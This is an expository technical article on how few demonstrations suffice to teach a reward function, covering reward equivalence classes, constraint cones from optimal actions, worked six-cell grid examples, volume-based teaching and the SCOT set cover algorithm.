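# How few demonstrations specify a reward: machine teaching and the reduction to set cover

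## Teaching a reward by demonstration

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner watches a demonstrator act, assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing a goal, and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores every situation) that would explain the behaviour. Machine teaching studies the same exchange from the demonstrator's side, where a teacher who already knows the reward looks for the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner can work out how to act. Together, the two fields address how many demonstrations are needed to teach a reward, and which ones.

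Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, used a road map to show why the choice of demonstration matters. A demonstrator who likes to travel through green shaded areas is heading for a target T and can start from A, B or C. All three trips are optimal, but a trip from A along the shaded road is the best evidence of that preference. The learner can infer only a preference about road lengths from a trip that starts at C, and nothing from one that starts at B, however many times it is repeated.

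### Environments, policies and rewards

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the squares of a map, say), actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a distribution over start states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. An environment together with a reward function R is a task. A policy π is a rule for which action to take in each state, and it may choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

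Discounting shrinks a reward by a factor of γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total of reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

The Q-value does the same for a state and a first action. The agent takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have done there, and follows the policy afterwards:

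Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ·E[ V(s′) ], where s′ is the state that follows

An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action whose Q-value no other action exceeds.

Most work on teaching rewards assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this assumption for a learner that picks up a task by watching an expert. Their running example was driving, in which a driver trades off safe distance, speed, lane changes, nearness to the kerb and more. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive competently but doubted they could write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the learner knows the relevant features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, but not their relative importance. The reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s, w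 lists one weight per feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. This form is less restrictive than it looks, since a feature can itself be a complicated function of the state.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, every discounted total of rewards is a sum of discounted feature counts with the same weights w. It is therefore enough to record these counts, which measure how much of each feature an agent will meet, with later encounters discounted. The vector of counts is written μ(s, a) when the agent starts by taking action a in state s, and μ(π) for a whole policy π, averaged over its start states. The value of the policy is w·μ(π).

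A grid of six cells makes this concrete. It comes from Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it has two rows of three. The top left cell is the exit, where the trip ends, the top middle cell is grey, and the other five, the exit included, are white. From the top right corner an agent can go straight through the grey cell, or down and around it through white cells only. At γ = 0.9 the detour passes five white cells and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 ≈ 4.10 of the white feature. The direct route collects 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 of white and 0.9 of grey. Now try two sets of weights:

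| Route from the top right corner | White count | Grey count | Return if white = −1, grey = −2 | Return if white = −1, grey = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through grey | 1.81 | 0.90 | −3.61 | −5.41 |
| Down and around | 4.10 | 0 | −4.10 | −4.10 |

The counts stay the same in both columns of returns. Only the weights change, and with them the better route.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

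Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward from optimal behaviour. They also characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and that set always has more than one member.

In the grid, with the white weight fixed at −1, grey weights of −3, −4 and −400 all give the same best policy in all six cells, with a detour from the top right corner. A learner therefore couldn't tell these three weights apart even if it saw the demonstrator's action in every state. Observed actions impose linear inequalities that narrow the set of candidate weights, but never to a single point. The set of all weight vectors under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal is called the reward equivalence class.

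Some rewards in the class are useless. If every state earns zero, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Lecture slides by Mario Martin list further sources of ambiguity. One is scale, since R and 5R lead to the same choices. Another is shaping, where a designer assigns a number to each state and, at every step, adds to the reward γ times the next state's number minus the present state's number. Over an endless trajectory, these additions cancel except for the start state's number, which no action can change.

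Martin's slides also list the constant reward as one that explains any policy. This holds for an agent that acts forever, because every course of action collects the same total from a constant. In a task with an exit, adding a constant can change which policy is best. For example, adding 5 to each cell of the grid with weights −1 and −4 changes the weights to 4 and 1, and an agent would then do best to stay on the white cells and never leave.

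Inverse reinforcement learning is commonly called ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) applies the term to optimal demonstrators and to two standard models of noisier ones, and calls the rewards consistent with the demonstrations the "feasible set". *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) repeats the point about the all-zero reward, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for ways to reduce the ambiguity when there are several demonstrators and none is optimal.

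A learner that has to act must still pick a reward from the class. Ng and Russell added tie-breakers that favour small rewards and a wide gap between the best action and the next best. Abbeel and Ng avoided this choice by matching the expert's feature counts. If the learner's feature counts are within a distance ε of the expert's, their returns differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length at most 1. The learner could therefore perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward. This suggests that a teacher can reasonably aim for good performance under the true reward, without requiring the learner to find the true weights.

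### Teaching as the inverse of learning

A learning algorithm takes data and returns a model. A machine teacher starts with the model and looks for data that will lead a given learner to it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference with the example of a threshold between 0 and 1. Items below the threshold are negative and the rest are positive. The goal is for the learner to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

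A learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn examples to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, because n random points leave a gap of roughly 1/n around the cut-off. An active learner, which chooses the points to be labelled, needs about 10 labels. It repeatedly requests the label of the midpoint and discards the half that cannot contain the cut-off. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one negative and one positive, placed 0.001 apart on either side of it. For a precision of one in a billion, the active learner needs about 30 labels and the teacher still needs two examples.

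An active learner has to ask questions to find the answer, whereas a teacher already knows it and needs examples only to convey it. The teacher needs them because it sometimes can't hand over the model directly. Zhu and colleagues imagine a geologist who can classify any rock but cannot transfer the decision rule into a student's head, and so picks rocks to show. Abbeel and Ng were in much the same position when they demonstrated driving.

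The general problem, in the form that matters here, is to choose a data set D so as to

minimise TeachingCost(D)
subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

θ̂ is the model that the learner ends up with, the risk measures how far that model falls short of what the teacher wanted, and the cost is often just the number of examples. The last condition is easy to skim over, but a teaching set works only for a particular kind of learner. Suppose the target is the line y = 2x. One point on the line, (1, 2), teaches it to a learner that fits by ordinary least squares and knows that the line passes through the origin. A ridge regression learner, which pulls its estimates towards zero, will conclude from the same point that the slope is 1 (with a penalty weight of 1). To get a slope of 2 into that learner, the teacher has to show it (1, 4), a point that is not on the line at all.

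Brown and Niekum wrote down the version for rewards. Asking the learner to recover the teacher's exact weights w\* would be hopeless, since the problem is ill-posed, so they measured policy loss instead. Let π\* be the teacher's policy and π̂ the policy that is optimal under the learner's inferred weights ŵ. Then

Loss(w\*, ŵ) = w\*·( μ(π\*) − μ(π̂) )

This is the return that the learner gives up, by the teacher's standards, when it acts on the reward it inferred. The teaching problem is to

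minimise |D|
subject to Loss(w\*, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D)

|D| can be the number of state-action pairs or the number of whole trajectories, and these can differ widely for the same task. Exact teaching means ε = 0.

On the six-cell grid, let the true weights be −1 for white and −4 for grey. A learner that infers −1 and −2 cuts through the grey cell when it starts in the top right corner, and loses 5.41 − 4.10 = 1.31. It acts correctly from everywhere else, so if the five cells other than the exit are equally likely starts, its policy loss is about 0.26. A learner that infers −1 and −400 has no policy loss, even though its grey weight is wrong by a factor of a hundred. The measure's one weakness is the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, so the loss could be almost anything. Brown and Niekum assume a learner that avoids such degenerate rewards whenever another reward fits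 the demonstrations.

### The teaching dimension

Learning theorists first studied the minimum size of a teaching set in classification. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, considered a learner that knows a list of possible concepts, each of which labels every item positive or negative. A teaching sequence for a concept is a sequence of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other on the list. The teaching dimension of the list is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the hardest concept to teach. Later authors, including Zhu and colleagues, also apply the term to a single target concept.

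Goldman and Kearns required the teaching sequence to work for every learner that chooses only concepts consistent with the examples. Without that requirement, the teacher and learner could agree in advance on a code in which the first item stands for the first concept, and so on, and one example would always be enough.

One of Goldman and Kearns's cases has items with five yes-or-no properties, written as binary strings. Each possible concept is a rule that requires certain properties to be present or absent. The target is "the first absent, the second and fifth present". The teacher first shows 01001 and 01111 as positive examples. The third and fourth properties differ between them, so the learner can tell that neither matters, and can also see what value each of the other three must have if it matters. The teacher then shows three negative examples, 11001, 00001 and 01000. Each changes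 one of those three properties in the first string, which shows that the property matters. The teacher has used five of the 32 possible examples, and Goldman and Kearns proved that four are not enough.

The number of examples needed to teach a concept depends as much on the alternatives as on the concept itself. Suppose there are ten items and eleven concepts. One concept labels every item positive, and each of the others labels a different item negative and the rest positive. The teacher can identify any of these ten concepts by showing its negative item, but must show all ten items to teach the all-positive concept, because each example rules out only one alternative. The teaching dimension of this set of concepts is therefore 10, and it falls to 1 if the all-positive concept is removed.

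The teaching dimension also gives a lower bound for active learners, which choose the items they want labeled. When such a learner identifies a concept, its questions and their answers form a teaching sequence for that concept, so it must ask at least as many questions as there are examples in the shortest teaching sequence. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) extends the teaching dimension to Markov decision processes, for a teacher that demonstrates different policies to teach different parts of the environment.

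### The set cover problem

For classification, Goldman and Kearns showed that finding a shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to set cover, an older problem in combinatorics. Given a universe of elements and a collection of sets that together contain every element, the task is to pick as few of the sets as possible while still containing every element.

Let the universe be the numbers 1 to 5 and the sets be

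- A = {1, 2, 3}
- B = {2, 4}
- C = {3, 4}
- D = {4, 5}

A and D alone cover the universe, and no smaller cover exists because only A contains 1 and only D contains 5. With four sets, there are only 15 combinations, so a reader can check them all by hand. Each additional set roughly doubles the number of combinations, and with 40 sets there are about a trillion.

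## What optimal behaviour proves about a reward

When teaching a reward is reduced to set cover, the elements to cover are linear inequalities on the feature weights. An optimal demonstrator reveals some of these inequalities with every action.

### From an action to an inequality

Suppose a demonstrator follows a policy π that is optimal for its weights w, and takes action a in state s. No alternative action b can then have a higher Q-value:

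Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b)

Since Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a), collecting the terms on the left gives

w·( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) ≥ 0

Each number in the bracket is how much more of one feature the agent encounters by starting with a than by starting with b. These numbers depend on the environment and the policy but not on w. With two features, w is a point in a plane, and the inequality restricts it to one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, and the allowed region is a half-space. In a state with four actions, a demonstrated action yields three half-spaces, one for each alternative.

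The weight vectors that satisfy a collection of these inequalities form a cone. If w satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of w, and if two vectors satisfy them, so does their sum.

Conversely, if w satisfies the inequalities in every state, for every action that π takes there and every alternative, then π is optimal for w. The inequalities mean that an agent with weights w never gains by departing from π for a single step. By the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, it can't gain by departing for longer either. The full set of inequalities therefore describes the reward equivalence class exactly.

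This result goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For a finite environment in which every state may have its own reward, their condition is

(P(π) − P(a)) (I − γP(π))⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

R is the column of state rewards, I is the identity matrix, and P(π) and P(a) are the tables of transition probabilities when the agent follows π or always takes action a. The product (I − γP(π))⁻¹R is the column of state values under π, so each row of the condition compares the expected value of the next state when the agent follows π with the expected value when it takes a. Brown and Niekum restated the condition in terms of feature counts, and their version also covers environments with infinitely many states.

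A set of demonstrations supplies only the inequalities for the states and actions in it. Fewer inequalities rule out fewer weight vectors, so the demonstrations give a cone that contains the whole class and is usually larger. The two cones are equal when every missing inequality is redundant, and a teacher selects demonstrations to make them equal. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) turns each demonstration of a robot's policy into a constraint on w in the same way, with a person as the learner.

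The derivation assumes the demonstrator makes no mistakes. A single suboptimal action produces an inequality that the true weights violate, so a learner that enforces it will rule them out.

### The inequalities in the six-cell grid

Brown and Niekum worked out the class for their six-cell grid, where the top left cell is the exit and the top middle cell is grey. Let w₀ be the weight of white and w₁ the weight of grey, with γ = 0.9. The demonstrator avoids the grey cell, so from the top right corner it goes down, left, left and up into the exit. If it starts on the grey cell, it steps left into the exit. The agent has four actions in every cell, and a move off the edge of the grid leaves it where it was.

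In the top right corner the demonstrator goes down although it could have gone left through the grey cell. The detour must therefore be at least as good:

w₀ + γw₀ + γ²w₀ + γ³w₀ + γ⁴w₀ ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by γ leaves

(1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁, or 2.539·w₀ ≥ w₁

The demonstrator could also have gone up, into the wall, and started one step later. That would have raised the white count from 4.095 to 4.686, so the inequality is −0.590·w₀ ≥ 0, which means w₀ ≤ 0. If white cells had a positive reward, the delay would have increased the total reward.

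The five cells other than the exit give 15 inequalities. Twelve reduce to w₀ ≤ 0. The other three are 2.539·w₀ ≥ w₁, w₀ ≥ w₁ (because the demonstrator goes left from the bottom middle cell rather than up through the grey cell), and 0.1·w₀ ≥ w₁ (because it leaves the grey cell at once). Because w₀ ≤ 0, the first of these three implies the other two. The remaining inequalities, w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539·w₀ ≥ w₁, define the class and enclose a wedge of about 21.5 degrees in the plane of weights.

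One trajectory from the top right corner yields both inequalities, and so the whole class. The other trajectory in Brown and Niekum's example runs along the bottom row and yields only w₀ ≥ w₁ and w₀ ≤ 0, a wedge of 45 degrees. That wedge includes w₀ = −1 and w₁ = −2, with which a learner starting in the top right corner wrongly cuts through the grey cell. It also includes w₀ = w₁ = −1, with which a learner has no reason to avoid grey.

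With the white weight at −1, each inequality turns into a threshold for the grey weight at which the best behaviour changes:

| Grey weight | What an optimal agent does |
|---|---|
| Below −2.539 | Never enters the grey cell |
| From −2.539 to −1 | Enters it from the top right corner only |
| From −1 to −0.1 | Also enters it from the bottom middle cell |
| Above −0.1 | Stays on it for good once there |

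The first step of the long trajectory, a single state-action pair, identifies the class only for a learner that already knows the rest of the policy. Comparing that step with left and up at the top right corner gave both inequalities, but the feature counts in those comparisons include what the demonstrator does afterwards, which a learner that has seen only one step down does not know. Such a learner could equally suppose that white is worth 1 and grey 0. An agent with those weights would stay on white cells forever and collect 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, whether it first went down or stayed put, so going down would be one of its best actions. The complete trajectory rules this out, because an agent that gained reward from white cells would not walk into the exit. It therefore identifies the class whether or not the learner already knows the policy.

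### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Some changes to a reward leave the optimal policy the same in every environment. One is multiplying the reward by a positive constant. Another is shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where the number Φ(s) is called the potential of s.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued what different kinds of behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward. For shaping, Skalse and colleagues give the effect on each action:

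Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All Q-values in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

The definition requires the potential to be zero in terminal states, which is why adding a constant to every reward is harmless in some tasks but not in others. Adding 5 to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −50 everywhere, since 0.9·(−50) + 50 = 5. This satisfies the definition if the agent acts forever, but not in the grid, where the trip ends and the potential must then be zero.

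No other change is safe in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that anything beyond positive scaling and shaping may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. In inverse reinforcement learning the learner usually does know the environment, and then many more changes leave no trace in behaviour. According to Skalse and colleagues, a reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

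E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality if and only if a is optimal in s under R₁. The numbers Ψ(s) are the state values under the new reward. One can build every such R₂ by choosing the values freely, setting the rewards of the optimal actions so that they reach those values, and making every other action fall short by any positive amount. Scaling and shaping don't offer this last freedom. Shaping preserves the size of every shortfall, and scaling multiplies all of them by a common factor.

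In the grid, weights of −1 and −4 produce the same policy in all six cells as weights of −1 and −400. With the first pair, going left from the top right corner falls short of the detour by 1.31, and bumping into the wall falls short by 0.59. With the second pair, going left falls short by 357.7 and bumping into the wall still by 0.59. No combination of scaling and shaping can increase one shortfall almost three hundredfold while leaving the other unchanged, so the two rewards differ by more than scaling and shaping.

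The grid's two features rule out shaping. Because the reward depends only on the current cell, shaping must add the same amount for a step into a wall as for a step to a neighbour, so all six cells must have the same potential. The exit would then need a different adjustment from the other white cells unless that potential were zero. Only the scale of the reward and the size of the shortfalls can still vary. Ng and Russell treated rewards that depend only on the state, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The ambiguity grows if the reward may also depend on the action and the state that follows. A designer can then raise the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lower it for another without affecting behaviour, so long as the average stays the same.

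Optimal behaviour shows only how actions rank, so a demonstrator that errs in a known way can reveal more than a perfect one. In the Boltzmann model, the demonstrator picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × shortfall), where β measures its reliability. With β = 1, it goes left from the top right corner about 11% of the time if the weights are −1 and −4, and about 24% of the time if they are −1 and −3, although the optimal policy is the same in both cases. For this model, Skalse and colleagues proved that the policy determines the reward up to shaping and the redistribution over outcomes just described. Their result assumes that β is known and that the action probabilities are exact. Estimating those probabilities exactly would take unlimited data, so the result does not show that a few flawed demonstrations reveal more than a few good ones.

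Optimal trajectories, by contrast, may never visit some states. Skalse and colleagues showed that the reward in those states is unconstrained, except that it must not make actions leading there attractive. For example, the trajectory from the top right corner never enters the grey cell, so it puts an upper bound on the grey weight but no lower bound. Observing the demonstrator in a second environment with the same reward can narrow the class of possible rewards, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed for noisy demonstrators.

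### Rewards on the edge of the class

A learner can have policy loss with a weight vector in the class, even when the reward is not constant across all states. Brown and Niekum claimed otherwise, but their own grid is a counterexample. A teacher therefore cannot rule out policy loss just by getting the learner to choose a weight vector in the class.

A white weight of 0 and a grey weight of −1 give a non-constant reward that satisfies both inequalities, since 2.539·0 ≥ −1 and 0 ≤ 0. An agent with these weights avoids the grey cell but has no reason to leave the grid. Taking the detour to the exit and wandering over the white cells forever both earn 0, so both are optimal.

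They differ greatly under the teacher's reward. Let the true weights again be −1 and −4. From a white cell, endless wandering has a return of −10, compared with between −4.10 and −1.90 for the teacher's policy. The policy loss averages about 7.2 over the five possible starting cells. The weights −1 and −2 lie outside the class but give a loss of only 0.26, so a learner inside the class can do far worse than one outside it.

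Brown and Niekum assume that an optimal policy chooses with equal probability among equally good actions. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. A learner that picks at random among the actions it considers best will eventually enter the exit, and its average loss is still about 4.3.

The mistake is in inferring the loss from membership in the class. If the learner's reward is in the class, the teacher's policy is optimal for it, but other policies may be optimal too, and the learner may choose one of those. This happens on the edges of the cone, where an inequality holds with equality and a bad action ties with a good one. On the grid's other edge, at −1 and −2.539, the detour and the direct route from the top right corner tie. A learner that takes the direct route loses 1.31 there and nothing elsewhere.

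How much this matters depends on how the learner picks its weights. The edges have no area, so a learner that samples at random from the wedge will almost never pick an edge reward. A learner that prefers simple rewards could easily pick one, since "grey is bad and nothing else matters" is about the simplest explanation of a detour around a grey cell. More demonstrations can't rule out the edge rewards, because every action the demonstrator takes is also optimal for them.

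Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, supplied a repair while working on a different problem. They wanted a short test, like a driving test, with which a person can check whether a robot's reward is acceptable. They pointed out that the class includes the all-zero reward and, in a similar grid, rewards that give white cells zero, and that a robot with such a reward need not behave as intended. Instead of the class they used the aligned reward set:

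all rewards R′ such that every policy optimal for R′ is also optimal for the true reward R

A reward R′ belongs to the class if the teacher's policy is optimal for it, but it belongs to the aligned reward set only if no unacceptable policy is optimal for it.

To find rewards in this set, Brown and colleagues changed the inequality from "at least" to "greater than":

w′·( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) > 0

This must hold in every state for each action a that is optimal under the true reward and each action b that is not. When each state has a single optimal action, the proof takes three steps. Under w′, the teacher's action has a strictly higher Q-value than every alternative if the agent follows the teacher's policy afterwards. By the policy improvement theorem, the teacher's policy is then optimal for w′, so these Q-values are the optimal ones. Every other action has a strictly lower optimal Q-value,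 so no optimal policy for w′ can include it.

In the grid, the conditions become 2.539·w₀ > w₁ and w₀ < 0, which is the wedge without its edges. They exclude the all-zero reward, so degenerate rewards need no separate rule. To test a robot whose weights are known, the tester stacks the difference vectors into a matrix, multiplies it by the weights and checks that every entry of the product is positive.

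Demonstrations show only that the chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives. The teacher can therefore narrow the learner's choice to rewards in the closed wedge, but the learner has to rule out the edges itself. One way is to prefer rewards with a wide gap between the best action and the next best, as Ng and Russell proposed, since that gap is zero on an edge.

### Ties between optimal actions

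Two actions can be equally good under the true reward, and some of these ties are harmless. With weights −1 and −0.5, an agent in the bottom right corner can go left and then up, or up and then left, and either way it visits two white cells, the grey cell, and the exit. The feature counts are identical, so the difference vector is zero and the resulting inequality, 0 ≥ 0, rules out no weights.

Other ties depend on an exact balance of weights. Suppose white and grey both have weight −1. From the bottom middle cell, going left and going up now take the same number of steps and give the same total reward. If the demonstrator sometimes does one and sometimes the other, the learner obtains w₀ ≥ w₁ and w₁ ≥ w₀, so w₀ = w₁. The wedge shrinks to a single ray, and the learner knows the ratio of the weights exactly. In general, a tie of this kind reduces the cone's dimension by one. The cone then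 has zero volume, even if much about the reward is still unknown, and Brown and Niekum point out that methods that measure a learner's uncertainty by volume therefore give misleading results.

The example also shows that excluding constant rewards was the wrong safeguard, because the true reward here is the same in every cell and still makes the shortest way out optimal.

If the demonstrator always breaks the tie in favour of left, the learner can infer only that w₀ ≥ w₁. The class is then a wedge of about 23.5 degrees (the second row of the table), and the true weights lie on its edge. Requiring a strict inequality against every alternative would therefore exclude the true reward. Brown and colleagues avoid this by requiring strict inequality only against actions that are suboptimal under the true reward.

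Their proof still has a gap when there are ties, because it takes for granted that the teacher's policy remains optimal under the new weights. Consider an agent that can go straight to an ending A, or to a junction from which it picks ending C or ending D. Each ending has its own feature, and nothing else carries reward. The teacher values A at 1 and the other two at 0, so it goes to A, and at the junction it would toss a coin. The only strict inequality compares A with the average of C and D:

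0.9·w(A) > 0.81·( w(C) + w(D) )/2

Weights of 1 for A, 10 for C and −10 for D pass the test, since 0.9 > 0. The 0 assumes a coin toss between C and D at the junction, but an agent with these weights would go there and choose C. Its return would be 8.1 by its own weights and 0 by the teacher's, whereas A would have returned 0.9 by the teacher's weights.

Requiring tied actions to have equal weights, w(C) = w(D), rules out the weights 10 and −10 and makes the three-step proof valid for any number of ties. The combined conditions, with equality among the optimal actions and strict inequality against the rest, match the characterisation by Skalse and colleagues of rewards that share all their optimal actions. They are somewhat stricter than necessary. Weights of 1, 0.1 and 0 would break the tie in favour of C, which the teacher would accept, and the agent would still go to A.

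## How choosing demonstrations becomes a set cover problem

A teacher wants the learner's cone of possible weights to shrink to the reward equivalence class in as few demonstrations as possible. Cakmak and Lopes measured this progress by the cone's volume. Brown and Niekum instead listed the constraints that define the class and looked for the fewest demonstrations that together reveal all of them, which is a set cover problem.

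### Shrinking the volume of possible weights

Cakmak and Lopes assume that every weight lies between −M and M, so the candidate weight vectors fill a square, a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Their algorithm scores a set of demonstrations by drawing many weight vectors uniformly from the cube and computing the fraction that satisfy every constraint from the demonstrations. This fraction estimates how much of the cube is still possible. The algorithm computes the fraction that would remain after adding each candidate trajectory, adds the trajectory that lowers it most, and repeats until the fraction falls below a chosen threshold. If the teacher picks at random among tied actions, the algorithm first chooses the start state with the best average score, then samples several trajectories from it and keeps the best one.

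In the six-cell grid with M = 1, the trajectory from the top right corner leaves 4.9% of the square, the one along the bottom row leaves 12.5%, and the single step up from the bottom left corner leaves 50%. The algorithm picks the trajectory from the top right corner, and that trajectory identifies the class.

However, the algorithm cannot detect that it can stop there. With a threshold of 4%, it would search forever, because no demonstration can make the cone smaller than the class. If the threshold is too high, it can stop while the cone still contains weights with a large policy loss. Brown and Niekum point out that the threshold would need tuning for every environment. In their own tests of the method, they dropped the threshold and stopped when no candidate lowered the fraction.

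The volume is also hard to compute. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Random sampling can estimate the volume, but only if enough samples land inside the cone. If the demonstrations reveal only the sign of each weight, the cone fills 1/2ᵏ of the cube, where k is the number of features. That is one part in 256 for eight features and about one in a billion for thirty. With thirty features, a million samples would almost certainly all miss the cone. The estimate would then be zero, and the algorithm would stop too early because no further demonstration could lower it.

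Ties cause the same error even with perfect estimates, because the cone has no volume once the teacher has demonstrated both sides of a tie. In Brown and Niekum's example, a grid with red and grey cells, the volume method calculates zero uncertainty and stops. None of its demonstrations starts in the top right corner or gives evidence about how red compares with grey.

This is not rare, because the greedy rule favors ties. Once the teacher has demonstrated one of two tied actions, a trajectory that returns to that state and takes the other reduces the volume to zero, and no trajectory can score better. Brown and Niekum considered a more refined sampler that moves around inside the cone, but it needs the cone to have an interior, and demonstrating both tied actions removes it. The teacher could also avoid the problem by always choosing the same action in the same state, but Brown and Niekum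 preferred not to use volumes at all.

### The cover and the SCOT algorithm

In Brown and Niekum's reduction, the universe to cover is the set of non-redundant constraints of the reward equivalence class. Each demonstration becomes the subset of these constraints that it reveals.

A cover determines the class because any constraint it leaves out is redundant. The algorithm can stop once it has a cover, so there is no threshold to tune.

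Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), starts from the true weights and computes the teacher's optimal policy, which is the only planning problem it has to solve. A brute-force search would have to run inverse reinforcement learning on every possible set of demonstrations, and 81 candidate demonstrations form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets.

The next step is to compute the discounted feature counts, which satisfy one linear equation per state:

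μ(s) = φ(s) + γ·E[ μ(s′) ], where s′ is the state that follows under the policy

In the six-cell grid, these equations can be solved by working back from the exit. The white counts along the detour are 1 at the exit, then 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and 4.10 at the top right corner. The grey cell has a white count of 0.9 and a grey count of 1. SCOT gets the counts for a different first action by using the same equation with the state that action leads to. Going left from the top right corner gives (1, 0) + 0.9·(0.9, 1) = (1.81, 0.9).

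SCOT then subtracts the counts of each alternative action from those of the optimal action to get the constraints. It scales every difference vector to length 1 so that it can recognise duplicates. The grid's 15 constraints reduce to four distinct ones, and only w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539·w₀ ≥ w₁ go into the universe.

To generate candidate demonstrations, SCOT follows the teacher's policy for a fixed number of steps from each possible start state. One trajectory per start state is enough if the policy is deterministic, while a policy that chooses at random among ties calls for several. Each trajectory reveals the constraints from all the states it visits:

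| Start of the trajectory | Different constraints revealed | Those in the universe |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | w₀ ≤ 0, 2.539·w₀ ≥ w₁, w₀ ≥ w₁ | Both |
| Grey cell | w₀ ≤ 0, 0.1·w₀ ≥ w₁ | w₀ ≤ 0 |
| Bottom right | w₀ ≤ 0, w₀ ≥ w₁ | w₀ ≤ 0 |
| Bottom middle | w₀ ≤ 0, w₀ ≥ w₁ | w₀ ≤ 0 |
| Bottom left | w₀ ≤ 0 | w₀ ≤ 0 |

Finally, SCOT covers the universe greedily. It repeatedly takes the trajectory that reveals the most uncovered constraints, and stops when none are left. In the grid, it stops after taking the trajectory from the top right corner, which covers every constraint. In larger problems, greedy selection can return more demonstrations than the smallest cover contains, but the number stays within a known bound.

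Brown and Niekum argue that SCOT always terminates because the constraints run out once the teacher has demonstrated every optimal action in every state. This assumes that the candidates include all of those actions. If trips in the grid could start only in the bottom row, no trajectory would visit the top right corner. SCOT would still have 2.539·w₀ ≥ w₁ in its universe, because it lists constraints for all states, and the loop as Brown and Niekum wrote it would never end. Allowing a start in every state prevents this for a deterministic teacher. If the teacher chooses at random, the sampled trajectories must also happen to include each tied action needed to cover the universe.

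The same construction works for other kinds of feedback. If a person says one trajectory is better than another, the difference between their feature counts gives a constraint of the same form. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these constraints to combine demonstrations with comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Its algorithm solves two set cover problems greedily, first choosing environments and then feedback within them.

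### Removing redundant constraints

If the teacher kept the redundant constraints, the grid would need two demonstrations instead of one. The universe would contain all four distinct constraints, and the trajectory from the top right corner does not cover 0.1·w₀ ≥ w₁. The teacher would have to add a trajectory from the grey cell, although the learner would gain no new information from it. In Brown and Niekum's tests on nine-by-nine grids, keeping the redundant constraints raised the average number of state-action pairs from 17.2 to 66.7. Larian and colleagues describe removing duplicates but not constraints implied by other constraints, so their covers may also include unnecessary feedback.

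A linear program, which minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, can test whether a constraint is redundant. To test a·w ≥ 0, we minimise a·w subject to all the other constraints. If the minimum is 0, the others already imply a·w ≥ 0. If a·w can be negative, the constraint is needed, and the minimum is minus infinity because scaling up w makes a·w arbitrarily negative.

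For w₀ ≥ w₁ in the grid, the test minimises w₀ − w₁ subject to the other constraints. These include w₁ ≤ 2.539·w₀, so w₀ − w₁ is at least −1.539·w₀, which can't be negative because w₀ ≤ 0. The constraint w₀ ≥ w₁ is therefore redundant. The constraint 2.539·w₀ ≥ w₁ is not redundant, because the weights −1 and −1 satisfy all the other constraints but give 2.539·w₀ − w₁ = −1.539.

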